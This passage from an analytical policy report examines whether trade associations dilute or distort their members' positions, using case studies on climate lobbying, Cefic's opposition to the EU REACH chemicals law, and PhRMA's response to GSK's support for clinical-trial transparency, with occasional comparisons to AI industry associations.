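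Surveys of members avoid the sampling problem. *Tricks of the Trade* (2014), a report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, used companies' answers to a questionnaire about their associations. Fifteen board members of the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) answered, and nine described their climate position as mixed or inconsistent with NAM's. These companies sat on the governing board, so simple exclusion can't explain the disagreement. However, more than half the companies that received the questionnaire declined to take part, and those that wanted to distance themselves from NAM had more reason to answer.

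Using a separate dataset on a European law about human rights and environmental harm in supply chains, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (BHRRC) similarly reports that associations generally opposed the law more than individual companies did. Nestlé, Unilever and L'Oréal publicly disagreed with some of their associations.

### Inside eight Brussels associations

Scores can't show how an association arrives at its position, so researchers have to ask the people involved. In *Lobbying by Trade Associations on EU Climate Policy*, Fagan-Watson, Elliott and Watson (2015) studied eight European associations for the Policy Studies Institute, a British research institute. They read the associations' responses to two official consultations and conducted ten interviews, with people including association staff, campaigners, investors, an electricity company and a former assistant to a member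 of the European Parliament. A foundation that promotes sustainable capitalism paid for the research. With so few interviews, the study is better at showing how associations can arrive at their positions than how common each process is.

One association representative said the goal was to get "as close to unanimity as we can get", but the association's position papers nearly always had a footnote naming an organisation that disagreed. A member whose objection is only recorded in a footnote does not have a veto, so Underdal's law doesn't strictly apply even to an association that values unanimity this much. The representative also said that some newer associations were more comfortable with majority decisions.

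BusinessEurope settled the details of its climate positions in working groups. An NGO employee said the relevant group consisted mainly of experts from energy-intensive companies, some of whom had been there for years. The former parliamentary assistant agreed that the most interested companies had the most influence. This fits the American finding that companies have more effect on associations whose boards seldom change. An association can therefore consult its members and still produce a position that many of them dislike, because members who don't care enough to send an expert take no part in the drafting.

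Association staff denied acting without their members' consent. One said every position started from meetings with members. But another representative thought many heavy-industry associations in Brussels were "a lot more black and white about the world" than their member companies.

The disagreement often concerned a particular measure rather than climate policy in general. In 2012 and 2013, the EU considered delaying the sale of 900 million emission permits to raise the carbon price. Shell reported mixed agreement with its oil associations because they supported the carbon market but opposed this change to it. A general statement of support for carbon pricing would have hidden the difference. Similarly, nearly everyone supports "responsible AI", so researchers comparing AI companies with their associations need positions on specific clauses.

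### The member with most to lose

Evidence from working groups suggests that the members most threatened by a policy decide the association's position on it. With so much at stake, they can win under any decision rule. For *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate*, Meager (2024) interviewed former sustainability chiefs at three large American technology companies. One said that fossil fuel companies are highly motivated because climate policy is existential for them, while for most other members it is "nice to have".

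The evidence from Canada is less clear. In Corporate Knights' *The backroom battle for Canada's climate future*, Kendra Haven of InfluenceMap argues that associations protect the members with the most to lose. All three of the country's main cross-sector associations received grades in the D range, worse than their members' average. But InfluenceMap found that only 12 of 45 high-emitting Canadian companies even partly supported climate policy, and none fully supported it. The rest opposed it or disclosed too little to be graded. So few companies expressed support that it's hard to say a threatened minority defeated a supportive majority.

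Coro Strandberg, a sustainability consultant, told the magazine that associations wait for their members to ask for change. She named several Canadian industries where this had happened, including cement. Cement companies emit a lot of carbon dioxide, so climate policy seriously threatens them. Yet their association worked with the government on a net-zero plan after investors' worries began to affect the companies' share prices. The association had only about five members, all large multinationals with similar interests, and they expected the world to keep buying cement. An oil company has less reason to expect to prosper under a strict climate policy.

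A threatened industry may therefore oppose a policy only if it sees no profitable way to comply. Electricity companies do have a profitable way, since they could sell more power if cars and heating became electric. In the letter *In support of a predictable and meaningful Emissions Trading System* (2026), Eurelectric and other business groups asked EU leaders not to weaken the carbon market.

### The largest member

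Large companies have the staff to attend working groups, and in America they also have most of the advantages on boards. In the fossil fuel industry, though, the largest members are often also the most threatened. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, reports that seven of the biggest oil and gas companies belong to a network of 55 associations lobbying in the EU and hold 16 of the 45 board seats it counted. Those companies might get their way because they are large or because they care so much about the outcome.

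Cases where the largest members are not the most threatened by a policy are more useful. Microsoft and Google are far larger than most members of the US Chamber, and both publicly supported a California bill requiring companies to disclose their emissions, but Meager reports that the Chamber's California branch opposed it. The European Round Table for Industry, which represents the leaders of Europe's largest companies, received a C+ in 2025, while BusinessEurope received a D-. If the largest companies were generally the source of the opposition, their own group should have scored worse. However, the Round Table did oppose parts of the EU's carbon pricing policy.

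These cases suggest that the most threatened members, rather than the largest ones, set an association's position. But a large company may choose not to use its influence. One of the former sustainability chiefs told Meager that technology companies valued the Chamber's work on tax, privacy and cybersecurity, and did not think the disagreement over climate outweighed it. Smaller companies may not have that choice. UCS found that many smaller companies in particular felt unable to change their associations' climate positions.

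None of these studies covers AI safety, where the threat a policy poses to each member could be quite different. A climate target might eventually make an oil company's main product unsaleable. A duty to test models before release would take frontier developers time and money but would not make any developer's main product unsaleable, so the most reluctant developer may oppose it less fiercely than an oil company opposes a climate target. An export ban on advanced chips is closer to the climate case because it removes part of Nvidia's market.

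### Letting the association take the blame

Members may also want their association to say what they would rather not say themselves. For example, a company can promise in its annual report to cut emissions and pay its association to fight rules that would require those cuts. In such cases, even a large gap between the companies' public positions and the association's is not dilution.

In Truthout's *How Forbes Global 2000 Companies Are Undermining Climate Policy*, Edward Collins of InfluenceMap argued that the world's 200 largest industrial companies were increasingly outsourcing their worst lobbying to associations because they were wary of putting their names to it. In the three years after the Paris climate agreement, 30% of these companies lobbied directly against climate policy, while 90% belonged to associations that did. The figures don't prove his claim, since a company can belong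 to an association for many other reasons. Shell replied that it judged each association as a whole and not on a single issue.

Some cases fit Collins's explanation more closely. *How a French Oil Executive Is Working With the Trump Administration* (Jordan and Marchand, 2026) reports that an executive from the French oil company TotalEnergies worked with American officials on behalf of the International Association of Oil and Gas Producers to delay EU rules on methane leaks. TotalEnergies had pledged to tackle such leaks. SOMO, a Dutch research and campaign group, investigated a lobbying group of about ten companies, including ExxonMobil, Chevron and JPMorgan Chase, that worked to weaken the EU's supply-chain law. Many of them had never publicly opposed the law.

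Outsourcing would also help explain why some companies are reluctant to disclose their memberships. UCS compared survey answers with the published board lists of four large associations and found that most of the companies listed did not acknowledge their seats.

But companies with a lot to lose often oppose climate policy in their own names. Makuch (2026), in *Steel and chemicals giants demand freeze to EU’s flagship climate policy*, reports that the chemicals company BASF and three steelmakers wrote to the president of the European Council in June 2026 to ask for an immediate halt to the rise in costs under the EU carbon market. Leaving the opposition to an association makes more sense for a company whose customers or investors would object, such as a bank or a maker of household goods.

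Associations can also claim more support than they have. In February 2026, industry representatives gave European leaders a letter on behalf of some 1,300 signatories asking for lower carbon costs. Weise (2026), in *Big EU lobby groups exaggerated industry attack on carbon price*, found that some of the companies denied supporting those demands. The same month, BusinessEurope called for changes to the carbon market, according to Bloomberg's *Europe's Biggest Business Lobby Calls for Carbon Market Overhaul* (2026). Two weeks later, an open letter representing more than 100 companies and investors, *European Industry needs the predictability of a robust EU Emissions Trading System* (2026), defended the market. Companies that wanted the associations to take unpopular positions for them would have had little reason to contradict them in public.

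Pascoe Sabido of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Truthout that companies sometimes accept other members' demands so that the association will take up their own. The five-member example left out this kind of trade. A company that makes such a trade hasn't lost a vote and doesn't secretly agree with the association, so its public disagreement might be sincere.

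A company may not have a single view to represent. Dominic Gogol, who works for a coalition of business groups that supports climate action, told Meager that a board can approve an emissions target without telling the company's own lobbyists. The sustainability report and the lobbyists' instructions would then differ without anyone intending to deceive. An AI developer's safety researchers and policy staff could differ in the same way, and it is usually the policy staff who attend association committees.

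Private correspondence between members and their associations would help separate these explanations, but outsiders rarely see it. InfluenceMap's *Disclosure on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) reports that nearly 90% of the world's largest companies disclose little or nothing meaningful about their indirect lobbying, such as lobbying through associations.

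## Chemicals: lobbying on the European REACH law

Europe's chemical producers lobbied for more than five years over REACH, the EU law on the registration, evaluation and authorisation of chemicals. Their association, Cefic, began with a fairly conciliatory president and then chose a combative one from BASF, one of the industry's largest companies. The case may therefore show whether a large member can change an association's position. Much of the inside information comes from campaigners against corporate lobbying, but it can be checked against Cefic's own statements and academic work.

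### What REACH requires

Before REACH, companies had to test chemicals that were new to the European market, but not those already on sale by September 1981. The older chemicals made up about 99% of the volume sold. To restrict one, the authorities had to show that it was dangerous. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bulldozing REACH* (2005), they had singled out 141 for closer scrutiny but had assessed only a third of these and regulated fewer than five.

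REACH moves the burden of proof to companies. Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year has to register it and supply safety data, with more tests for larger volumes. Authorities evaluate some of the registrations and can demand more information. Companies need special permission, called authorisation, to use the most worrying chemicals, such as those that cause cancer or accumulate in the body. *Surviving REACH* (Massey 2005), a guide for companies that buy chemicals, puts the number of older chemicals on the market at about 30,000. Producers would have eleven years to register them all.

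The European Commission set out its plan for REACH in a White Paper in February 2001. Later that year, both the member governments and the European Parliament asked for something stronger. In May 2003 the Commission published a draft for consultation and received more than 6,500 comments, half of them from industry. That September, the leaders of Britain, France and Germany wrote to the Commission's president to warn that REACH endangered the industry's competitiveness. The formal proposal in October was much weaker than the White Paper. Parliament and the governments reached a compromise on 30 November 2006 (Lindgren and Persson 2008, *The Structure of Conflict over EU Chemicals Policy*). Both had approved it by 18 December, the governments unanimously.

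### Cefic's change of tone

In 2005, Cefic's members were national chemical associations from 25 countries, some 30 large companies and about 500 other businesses. Jean-Pierre Tirouflet of the French company Rhodia was its president from June 2000 to June 2002. Corporate Europe Observatory says his strategy was to present the industry as a constructive ally on health and the environment.

In its response to the White Paper, *CEFIC supports objectives of the white paper on the EU Chemicals Policy*, Cefic endorsed the plan's aims and pointed to a voluntary programme to supply safety information on 1,000 chemicals. But it objected to basing authorisation on a chemical's hazard, meaning its intrinsic properties, instead of its risk, which also depends on people's exposure to it. Cefic was still making this objection five years later.

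The industry's tone hardened before BASF took over the Cefic presidency. In autumn 2001, the German chemical association VCI bought newspaper advertisements urging members of the European Parliament to vote against a report that supported strict rules. That November, while Tirouflet was still president, Cefic's director-general wrote to the members that there was "little direct evidence of widespread ill health" from man-made chemicals.

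Barendregt (2007) interviewed lobbyists, politicians and an official in the Commission's enterprise department for a master's thesis, *Influencing the EU REACH policy process*. The official said industry had taken little part in the technical discussions before the White Paper, found the result much greener than it expected, and panicked.

Eggert Voscherau, BASF's vice-chairman, became Cefic's president in June 2002. Inger Schörling, the Swedish Green politician who had written the report VCI attacked, recalled that the talk of cooperation and dialogue then disappeared. The change was less abrupt in Voscherau's first speech. Process Engineering's *Regulation wrangles* (2002) reports that he complained that bringing new chemicals to market cost ten times as much in Europe as in America, but also cited the industry's falling accident rates and emissions.

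By the following summer he was much blunter. Process Engineering's *Weighty matters* (2003) describes how he lifted the 1,200-page draft over his head at Cefic's annual meeting and said that 30,000 companies would have to read and implement it. He also said the proposals would "de-industrialise Europe". The industry now had a detailed text to attack, which may explain some of the change.

In the summer of 2003, BASF's Jürgen Strube became president of UNICE, the confederation of national business federations now called BusinessEurope. For about a year, BASF executives led both bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as a sign of how determined BASF was to use business lobbying against REACH. However, Strube's predecessor at UNICE was chairman of another chemical company, UCB, so the industry already had a strong position there.

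When Voscherau's term at Cefic ended in June 2004, Peter Elverding of the Dutch company DSM succeeded him, but Cefic kept up its opposition. *Profits before Health and Environment* (Foster and Mackenzie 2005), a report for the campaign group Friends of the Earth Europe, lists Cefic's demands at the end of 2005, including less data on chemicals made in small volumes and no compulsory plans for replacing dangerous ones. If BASF's presidency had been the main reason for Cefic's opposition, a new president should have made more difference. However, BASF was still an important member, and a new president can't easily reverse positions that an association has defended for years.

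### What industry said it would cost

Most of the public argument was about money and jobs. The table gives the main forecasts, as Corporate Europe Observatory reports them.

| Source | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Cefic, first estimate | €8 billion over 10 years for testing alone |
| Commission study, May 2002 | €3.6 billion over 11 years for testing alone |
| Cefic, in reply | €20–30 billion in total |
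| Arthur D. Little for German industry, December 2002 | In the worst case, 2.35 million German jobs lost and production down by over 20% |
| Arthur D. Little, August 2003 | 1.7 million German jobs lost |
| Commission, October 2003 | €2.3 billion over 11 years |

The Commission's last figure comes to about €200 million a year, or 0.04% of the industry's annual sales. The forecasts aren't strictly comparable, because they refer to different versions of the plan and some cover only testing.

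In 2004, a Dutch government review of 36 studies found broad agreement on the direct costs of testing and registration. The dispute was over indirect costs. If testing a chemical costs more than the chemical earns, its producer may stop selling it, and customers then have to redesign their products. The Commission thought these costs would be roughly as large as the direct ones, while industry's studies put them at up to 650 times the direct costs.

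Cefic and UNICE then commissioned the consultancy KPMG to do another study. Two environmental groups that had been advising on it withdrew, complaining that it concentrated on cases where business would suffer. Yet Massey reports that KPMG expected that registration would drive no low-volume chemicals off the market, and thought companies were unlikely to leave the EU to avoid REACH. The study's results were much closer to the Commission's view than to Voscherau's.

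Job losses in Germany came nowhere near the predicted two million. *Too little, too late*, an analysis by the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of green groups that campaigned for the law, uses Cefic's own data to put REACH at less than 3% of the industry's regulatory costs. BASF itself later said that REACH had been worth the investment, according to Cleanzine's *German chemical giant says REACH is worth the investment*. Neither source gives a measured total cost to compare with the forecasts, and the law companies paid to comply with was lighter than the one proposed in the White Paper.

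Some companies doubted the alarming forecasts at the time. An investor survey of 22 chemical companies, including BASF and Bayer, found that most could not estimate the effect on their own business, though many were confident that it would not be material. Corporate Europe Observatory uses this to argue that the associations misrepresented their members. But a company may want to avoid even a cost it considers small, and Cefic also spoke for smaller producers that might have found the same tests much harder to afford.

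### Who disagreed with Cefic

Lindgren and Persson surveyed people who had worked on REACH in governments, EU institutions, companies, associations and campaign groups. They received 651 replies between December 2005 and June 2006, a response rate of 37%. They combined respondents' levels of agreement with seven contested proposals into a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more support for stricter regulation. Representatives of environmental interests averaged about 0.82 and those of industry about 0.57.

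In the survey, the type of interest people represented explained about 16% of the variation in their views, while their country's wealth and the size of its chemical industry together explained less than 0.5%. This division of opinion does not match the industry's picture of REACH as a Swedish idea that would ruin Germany. The survey measured opinions, not power, so German companies could still have had more influence than others.

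Lindgren and Persson also found that respondents' views depended little on the kind of organisation they worked for. Association staff were therefore probably not much more hostile to REACH than people in companies, which counts against the idea that Cefic distorted its members' views. However, the company employees in the survey were mostly people who had spoken at conferences on REACH, and they may have helped write their associations' positions. Lindgren and Persson also grouped chemical producers with their customers, so the survey can't show whether those two groups disagreed.

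Foster and Mackenzie sent questions directly to 31 of Cefic's corporate members, and 18 replied. Few answered every question, and Akzo Nobel, Borax, Repsol YPF and Rhodia sent identical letters.

| Cefic's position | Agreed | Differed | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank chemicals by risk, using a reduced set of data | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Require only "appropriate available information" on chemicals made in volumes of 1–10 tonnes | 8 | 0 | 10 |
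| Set no time limit on authorisations | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Don't force companies to replace a dangerous chemical if they can control the risk | 2 | 4 | 12 |

None of the companies that replied asked for more data than Cefic did, so there is no sign of dilution on that subject. The companies disagreed more about authorisation. BP, DuPont and Unilever accepted time limits with conditions. Bayer and Dow rejected compulsory substitution, while BASF, BP, DuPont and Procter & Gamble accepted the principle. Some of these differences were small. DuPont, for example, would support replacing a chemical only if no other measure could control the risk, which is close to what Cefic wanted.

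The clearest dissent came from Britain's Chemical Industries Association, a member of Cefic. Lloyd's *Reach for a new policy* describes how the association and the Confederation of British Industry, a member of UNICE, agreed on a text with Greenpeace. All three accepted that authorisations for the most dangerous chemicals should have time limits. The association still agreed with Cefic that the law should rank chemicals by risk, and it opposed making companies share all their hazard data because it feared this would expose trade secrets.

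Outright support for a strong REACH came mainly from companies that buy chemicals. Massey names the retailers Marks and Spencer and Boots, the appliance maker Electrolux and the construction company Skanska. Skanska had used a compound containing toxic acrylamide in a railway tunnel. Cattle and fish died nearby, workers reported symptoms of nerve damage, and prosecutors charged some Skanska managers. The clothing chain H&M, which kept its own list of banned chemicals, complained that checking what its suppliers used was expensive. REACH would require producers to supply more of that information.

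None of these companies appears among the corporate members that Foster and Mackenzie contacted. A retailer could belong to UNICE only indirectly, through a national federation. Like Anthropic at ITI, any that did was helping to pay for lobbying it disagreed with. The companies made their case instead through the International Chemical Secretariat, which was set up by four Swedish environmental groups and published Massey's guide. Euro Coop, an association of consumer cooperatives, went further and joined Greenpeace, WWF and others in issuing a statement, *Member states fail to address the chemical threat*, that demanded compulsory substitution.

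Greenpeace's representative told Barendregt that it had set out to encourage this split between chemical producers and makers of consumer goods, and had used IKEA to show that companies could replace dangerous chemicals. But UNICE's representative said that business had decided to speak with one voice, so that officials would hear from all of industry, not just the chemical producers. UNICE didn't entirely succeed. The Commission official thought that individual industries had put their own interests first, and that the chemical industry's statements were compromises that officials found hard to follow.

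Massey acknowledges that most chemical users had not taken an active part in the debate. Many worried about higher prices or losing chemicals they needed, so support from a few famous brands doesn't prove that most users wanted a stricter law.

### What changed in the law

Most of the weakening happened before Parliament began its detailed work. Between May and October 2003, the Commission dropped a general duty of care, which would have made producers responsible for supplying safe chemicals even where no specific rule applied. It reduced the tests for chemicals made in amounts of one to ten tonnes and stopped requiring safety reports for them. It also let companies keep more information confidential. A producer could get permission to keep selling a very dangerous chemical, even if a safer alternative existed, by showing that it had the risks under "adequate control".

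The threshold for registration stayed at one tonne, although Barendregt credits Cefic with raising it to ten, and representatives of both Cefic and Greenpeace told him the same. Between one and ten tonnes, companies still had to register but avoided the safety report and much of the testing.

Later changes removed some requirements and added others. Britain chaired the governments' negotiations in the second half of 2005, and its compromise text (UK Presidency, 2005) exempted minerals and ores from registration. The text also required companies registering the same chemical to share data, which could save up to €606 million. Barendregt counts the data-sharing requirement as another success for Cefic, although Lloyd had argued against making sharing compulsory.

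After the governments agreed, the British association's director-general spoke of a law that industry "can live with", according to European Rubber Journal's *Chemical federations welcome latest REACH deal*. Cefic was less happy with Parliament's environment committee, which had backed compulsory substitution, and complained that the committee's changes would make REACH more bureaucratic and less workable.

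Cefic did compromise somewhat. European Rubber Journal's *CEFIC, Union agree joint position on REACH* (November 2006) reported that Cefic, the chemical employers and the chemical workers' union had accepted substitution, provided that a company could not adequately control the risk, an alternative existed, and social and economic conditions allowed the change.

The final law went further than this. It subjects authorisations to time-limited review and requires applicants to submit a substitution plan if a suitable alternative exists. Producers of the most persistent and accumulative chemicals cannot get permission by showing that they adequately control the risks. Cefic lost on time limits and compulsory substitution plans, both of which it had opposed.

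Lobbying probably explains a good part of the cuts in 2003, since they gave industry much of what it had asked for. One EU diplomat told Corporate Europe Observatory that the lobbying had been "absolutely crucial". But there was other pressure for cuts. The American government, working with its own chemical industry, instructed its embassies to lobby European capitals. The Commission's enterprise department was gaining influence over the proposal at the expense of the environment department, and governments were worried about slow growth. Industry had encouraged some of this pressure, so the effect of its own lobbying is impossible to measure separately.

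The industry could not stop the law either. Selin (2007) argues in *Coalition Politics and Chemicals Management in a Regulatory Ambitious Europe* that a fairly small green coalition got the law adopted because it had influential members in the Commission, the Parliament and the Council of Ministers.

### The largest member or the weakest?

BASF seems to have decided Cefic's position. Cefic's president came from BASF during the campaign's most aggressive two years, and BASF argued harder in public than any other company. But it was not obviously the weakest member. BASF told Foster and Mackenzie that by 2002 it had almost finished compiling a defined set of safety data on every substance it handled in volumes of a tonne or more, under a voluntary German agreement. An exemption for low-volume chemicals would therefore have helped BASF less than a competitor with no data. BASF's answer on substitution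 was also milder than Bayer's or Dow's.

Small producers may have had more to lose, because the cost of a test is harder to recover from a few tonnes of sales. Cefic talked about them often. Corporate Europe Observatory calls this an attempt to distract from the multinationals. That is plausible, but small companies' difficulties could still have been real.

The dispute over time limits is the best candidate for dilution towards the weakest member. Cefic opposed them in 2003. In 2005, the British association and three large companies accepted them, but Cefic still opposed them. Under unanimity, a few determined members could have blocked a change. Most members may also have agreed with Cefic's position. We can't tell which, because 11 of the 18 companies gave no direct answer.

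The simplest explanation for Cefic's other demands is that the producers agreed with each other. Seventeen of the 18 companies backed Cefic's central demand after BASF had given up the presidency. Voscherau probably made Cefic more vocal and more effective, especially in Germany, without leading it to demand anything that most members did not want.

Dilution seems more likely in UNICE, which represented both the producers and their customers. Its leaders made REACH a top priority while a BASF executive was president. As in the Brussels working groups on climate policy, the companies with most at stake seem to have set the position while most of the others stayed quiet. Some of the quiet companies may have agreed with it. At least one UNICE member, the British federation, was willing to accept stricter rules on authorisation, as its text with Greenpeace shows.

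### The revision of REACH

The Commission promised in 2020 to tighten REACH as part of its Green Deal, a programme of environmental laws. That October, Cefic elected another BASF executive, chief executive Martin Brudermüller, as its president, according to DeSmog's *European Chemical Industry Council (CEFIC)*. VCI was again among the loudest opponents of new rules, as Social Europe's *Which comes first—Big Toxics’ profits or health?* describes.

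Over the next few years, the Commission began to talk about simplifying REACH instead. The Loop's *Balancing EU chemical policies* notes that Cefic and VCI both signed the Antwerp declaration, an industry appeal for less red tape. The European Environmental Bureau says that the Commission's plans echoed Cefic's main demands. *European Commission Puts Plans to Tighten Chemical Regulations on Hold* (Faulkner, 2026), citing an article in *Le Monde*, reports that the Commission abandoned its plan to tighten the law in May 2026 because of industry pressure and economic concerns.

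REACH, the 2006 law, remains in force. While it was being negotiated, a failure to agree would have left most older chemicals untested, so delay helped the opponents of regulation. A failure to agree now leaves REACH in place, and anyone who wants to loosen it has to win a new vote.

Public dissent among Cefic's members is hard to find. BASF stood apart from the rest of the industry when it said REACH was worth the investment, but it was praising a law it had already paid to comply with, not asking for a stricter one. A company in that position has good reason to keep rules that new competitors must also meet, but much less reason to want new tests for itself.

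## Pharmaceuticals and telecoms: when members disagree with their association

Cefic's members seldom criticised it in public during the fight over REACH. In two later disputes, companies disagreed openly with their associations but did not resign. In 2013 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) backed a campaign to publish all clinical trials, a day after its American association had attacked the campaigners. In 2015 the wireless carrier Sprint told the US telecoms regulator that it could accept a stricter legal basis for internet rules. Its association, CTIA, opposed that legal basis and later challenged it in court.

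### Why unpublished trials matter

Drug companies test their own products, and doctors rely on the results. If a company publishes only the trials in which a drug did well, the drug will look safer and more effective than it is. Ben Goldacre, a British doctor, had attacked the industry's secrecy in his book *Bad Pharma*. In *How to Get All Trials Reported* (Goldacre, 2015), he argued that doctors, researchers and patients routinely lack information about the methods and results of trials, and that this harms care.

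Researchers linked GSK's diabetes drug Avandia to heart attacks and strokes. According to Contract Pharma, a trade magazine, GSK left certain safety data about Avandia out of its reports to the American drug regulator, the FDA, between 2001 and 2007. In 2012, GSK agreed to plead guilty and pay a criminal fine of $242.6 million as part of a $3 billion settlement.

The Swiss company Roche was in a dispute over its flu drug Tamiflu. The Cochrane Collaboration, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, first concluded that Tamiflu prevented serious complications. It later withdrew that conclusion for healthy adults and complained that Roche had not handed over all the data it had promised.

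At a minimum, a company can disclose that a trial exists by registering it. It can also publish a summary of the results, the full clinical study report, or anonymised data on each patient. A study report can run to thousands of pages. *Pharmaceutical companies' policies on access to trial data, results, and methods* (Goldacre, Lane and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that these reports contain twice as much information on benefits and harms as journal articles do.

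There are reasons to be cautious about the more detailed forms. In a 25-patient trial for a rare disease, someone might be able to identify a participant even from anonymised data. Competitors could also use a company's unpublished findings to help win approval for a rival product. The privacy argument is much stronger for patient-level data than for study reports, because a company can remove patients' details from a report before publishing it.

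### GSK's promise and the joint principles

AllTrials, the campaign that GSK joined, began in early 2013 with support from Goldacre and the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). In February the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main US association of large drug companies, called their demands "irresponsible". It said that releasing patient-level data would endanger privacy, discourage people from joining trials and lead outsiders to second-guess regulators. PhRMA did not mention GSK, a member, which announced its support for AllTrials the next day. Contract Pharma called the disagreement "a rare public schism". Pharmafile's *GSK announces AllTrials support* (2013) reports that GSK was the first drug company to sign up.

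By July, PhRMA had changed its approach and issued a joint commitment on disclosure with the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA). The table compares what GSK had promised with PhRMA's *Principles for Responsible Clinical Trial Data Sharing*.

| Subject | GSK, by February 2013 | Joint principles, July 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Study reports | Publish full reports for all its medicines, after approval and publication of the results | Publish at least a synopsis after approval in the US and EU; consider researchers' requests for the full report |
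| Older trials | Publish reports of outcome trials of approved medicines, back to GSK's formation in 2000 | Publish synopses filed with regulators from January 2014 |
| Abandoned drugs | Publish full reports | No study report or synopsis, but submit the main results to a journal |
| Patient-level data | Share on request, with an independent panel to review requests | Share on request, with a review board that includes outsiders |
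| Journal articles | Seek publication for all trials of its medicines | Consider all trials, but submit at least late-stage (phase 3) trials and medically important results |
| Results for participants | No promise in the announcement | Work with regulators to provide factual summaries |

The biggest difference concerns full study reports. GSK would put them on a public register, while a company following the principles could publish a short synopsis and make researchers apply for the rest. The cut-off date mattered too, since most drugs that doctors prescribed in 2013 had gone through trials years earlier. John Castellani, PhRMA's president, gave two reasons for leaving out old data. Patients in older trials might not have consented to disclosure, and companies already had to monitor many approved drugs after they went on sale. The consent argument has some force for patient-level data,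 but GSK intended to publish old study reports with the patients' information removed.

The associations came much closer to GSK's position on patient-level data. Gaffney (2013) noted in *PhRMA, EFPIA Call for Clinical Data Transparency* that their proposal for this data resembled a plan GSK had released in October 2012. Five months after calling the release of such data irresponsible, PhRMA asked its members to share it with researchers. This was not a complete reversal, because PhRMA had objected to unrestricted release.

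Doshi (2013), in *EFPIA-PhRMA's principles for clinical trial data sharing have been misunderstood*, objected to press reports that every member had agreed to set up an independent or external panel to judge requests. The principles require only that each board "include" people who are not employees, so a board with one outside doctor and six company scientists would qualify.

The associations also chose loose wording for journal articles. A company can truthfully say it has "considered" a trial for publication and then not publish it. Goldacre and colleagues later found the same word in the policy of the German company Merck Serono and cited it as an example of ambiguous language.

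### What other members wanted

Like GSK, Roche went further than the associations. In February 2013 it said it supported the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, in proactively publishing data from all trials that support a drug's approval. A letter to the BMJ, *Re: GSK backs campaign for disclosure of trial data*, asked why Roche put up so many obstacles if it was serious, which is a fair question given the Tamiflu dispute.

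Other companies wanted much less disclosure. Two American firms, AbbVie and InterMune, sued the EMA to stop it from releasing the kind of document that GSK had promised to publish. AbbVie was a PhRMA member until 2022, when it was one of several companies to leave in a short period. PhRMA and EFPIA planned to intervene in AbbVie's case, and a Pfizer employee led the work. So while GSK was setting up a team to release its own study reports, it was paying dues to two associations that were preparing to take part in a lawsuit over such reports.

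Most members fell between these positions or kept quiet. After the principles came out, Pfizer said it was reviewing its policies to make sure they reflected the new commitments, which suggests it did not already meet all of them. Gaffney found Eli Lilly's statement "far more guarded". According to Contract Pharma, the British drug industry's association also opposed releasing the data but was more restrained than PhRMA.

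Smaller companies had a different problem, which was finding the staff to redact reports and review requests. The Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), which has many small members, issued its own data-sharing principles and mentioned limited resources as a consideration, according to Applied Clinical Trials. An association dominated by large companies could ask for more without exceeding any member's resources.

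### Lobbying on the European law

While the associations were drafting their principles, the EU was writing a new law on clinical trials. Outsourcing-Pharma's *EFPIA and PhRMA Accused of Mobilising Patients Against EU Trial Transparency Plans* (2013) reports that a European Parliament committee voted in May for greater openness. The EMA also planned to use its own authority to publish data, and opened a consultation in June.

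In July *The Guardian* reported on a leaked EFPIA memo, which eyeforpharma's *The Devil is in the Detail* later printed in full. EFPIA's director general, Richard Bergström, told members that the boards of both associations had approved a lobbying plan. The plan included "mobilising patient groups" to express concern about unscientific reuse of data, and working with other industries worried about trade secrets. EFPIA did not want the law to define commercially confidential information. It would also try to delete a passage stating that study reports do not generally contain such information, although Bergström said the existing text was acceptable if this failed.

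Bergström told eyeforpharma that the plan aimed to win support for the principles, and that "mobilise" was ordinary industry language. The European Patients' Forum's *Clarifications of editorial content to the article* (2013) denied that the industry was mobilising it, and pointed out that it had consistently called for the publication of all trial results. The *Guardian* reporter said some recipients of the memo were uncomfortable with the strategy. GSK publicly denied mobilising patient groups.

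The joint principles were part of this lobbying. In the announcement, EFPIA (2013) called them "a responsible alternative" to the European proposals. When reporters asked whether the associations would support a law requiring companies to follow the principles, Castellani said such a law would be "unnecessary". The principles raised the standard for any member that had been disclosing less, but the associations also used them to argue against a higher standard that would bind everyone.

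The argument failed. The final law, *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), requires a summary of every trial's results within a year of its end, whatever the outcome, with a version for lay readers. A company that applies to sell a drug must also submit the full study report to a public database within 30 days of the decision or of withdrawing the application. The law kept the passage EFPIA wanted to delete, and a comment submitted to a later European Medicines Agency consultation cited it to support the view that study reports should generally not be confidential once the approval process is over.

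Companies can still argue over individual passages because the database leaves out personal data and commercially confidential information, according to the National Law Review. The EU's highest court later ruled that no general presumption of confidentiality applies to study reports, according to Out-Law's *EMA clinical study report disclosures policy backed*.

The law took effect only in January 2022. Until then, the EMA's own publication policy was meant to cover new drugs. *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* (Modi, Kichenadasse and colleagues, 2023) reports that the agency stopped publishing study reports in 2018 because it lacked the resources. The voluntary principles therefore continued to matter after the vote on the law.

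### How much members disclosed

Goldacre and colleagues examined the published policies of 42 companies as of April 2016. Among the 23 largest, 22 had some policy on study reports, but only two of those policies covered trials of unlicensed treatments. Every element of good practice except one was promised by at least one company, so GSK's example was not unrealistic for a large firm.

Twenty-two of the companies belonged to PhRMA. Two of them had policies weaker than the industry's joint position on registering trials, and three had policies weaker than its position on sharing summary results. The associations had first adopted those positions in 2005. When the researchers asked whether the commitments bound all members, PhRMA and EFPIA replied that following them was voluntary but that their boards encouraged it.

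The audit measured what companies promised, but 11 of the 23 companies that replied to the researchers said their actions went beyond their public policies. Novo Nordisk said it considered all requests for data but did not advertise this, to avoid encouraging requests outside its stated limits, so a researcher who read the policy would not have known to ask.

The associations' own surveys are more favourable. In its reply to the audit, EFPIA (2017) reported that 98% of 44 surveyed companies shared data beyond what the law required. Companies had approved 750 of the 935 data requests they had decided.

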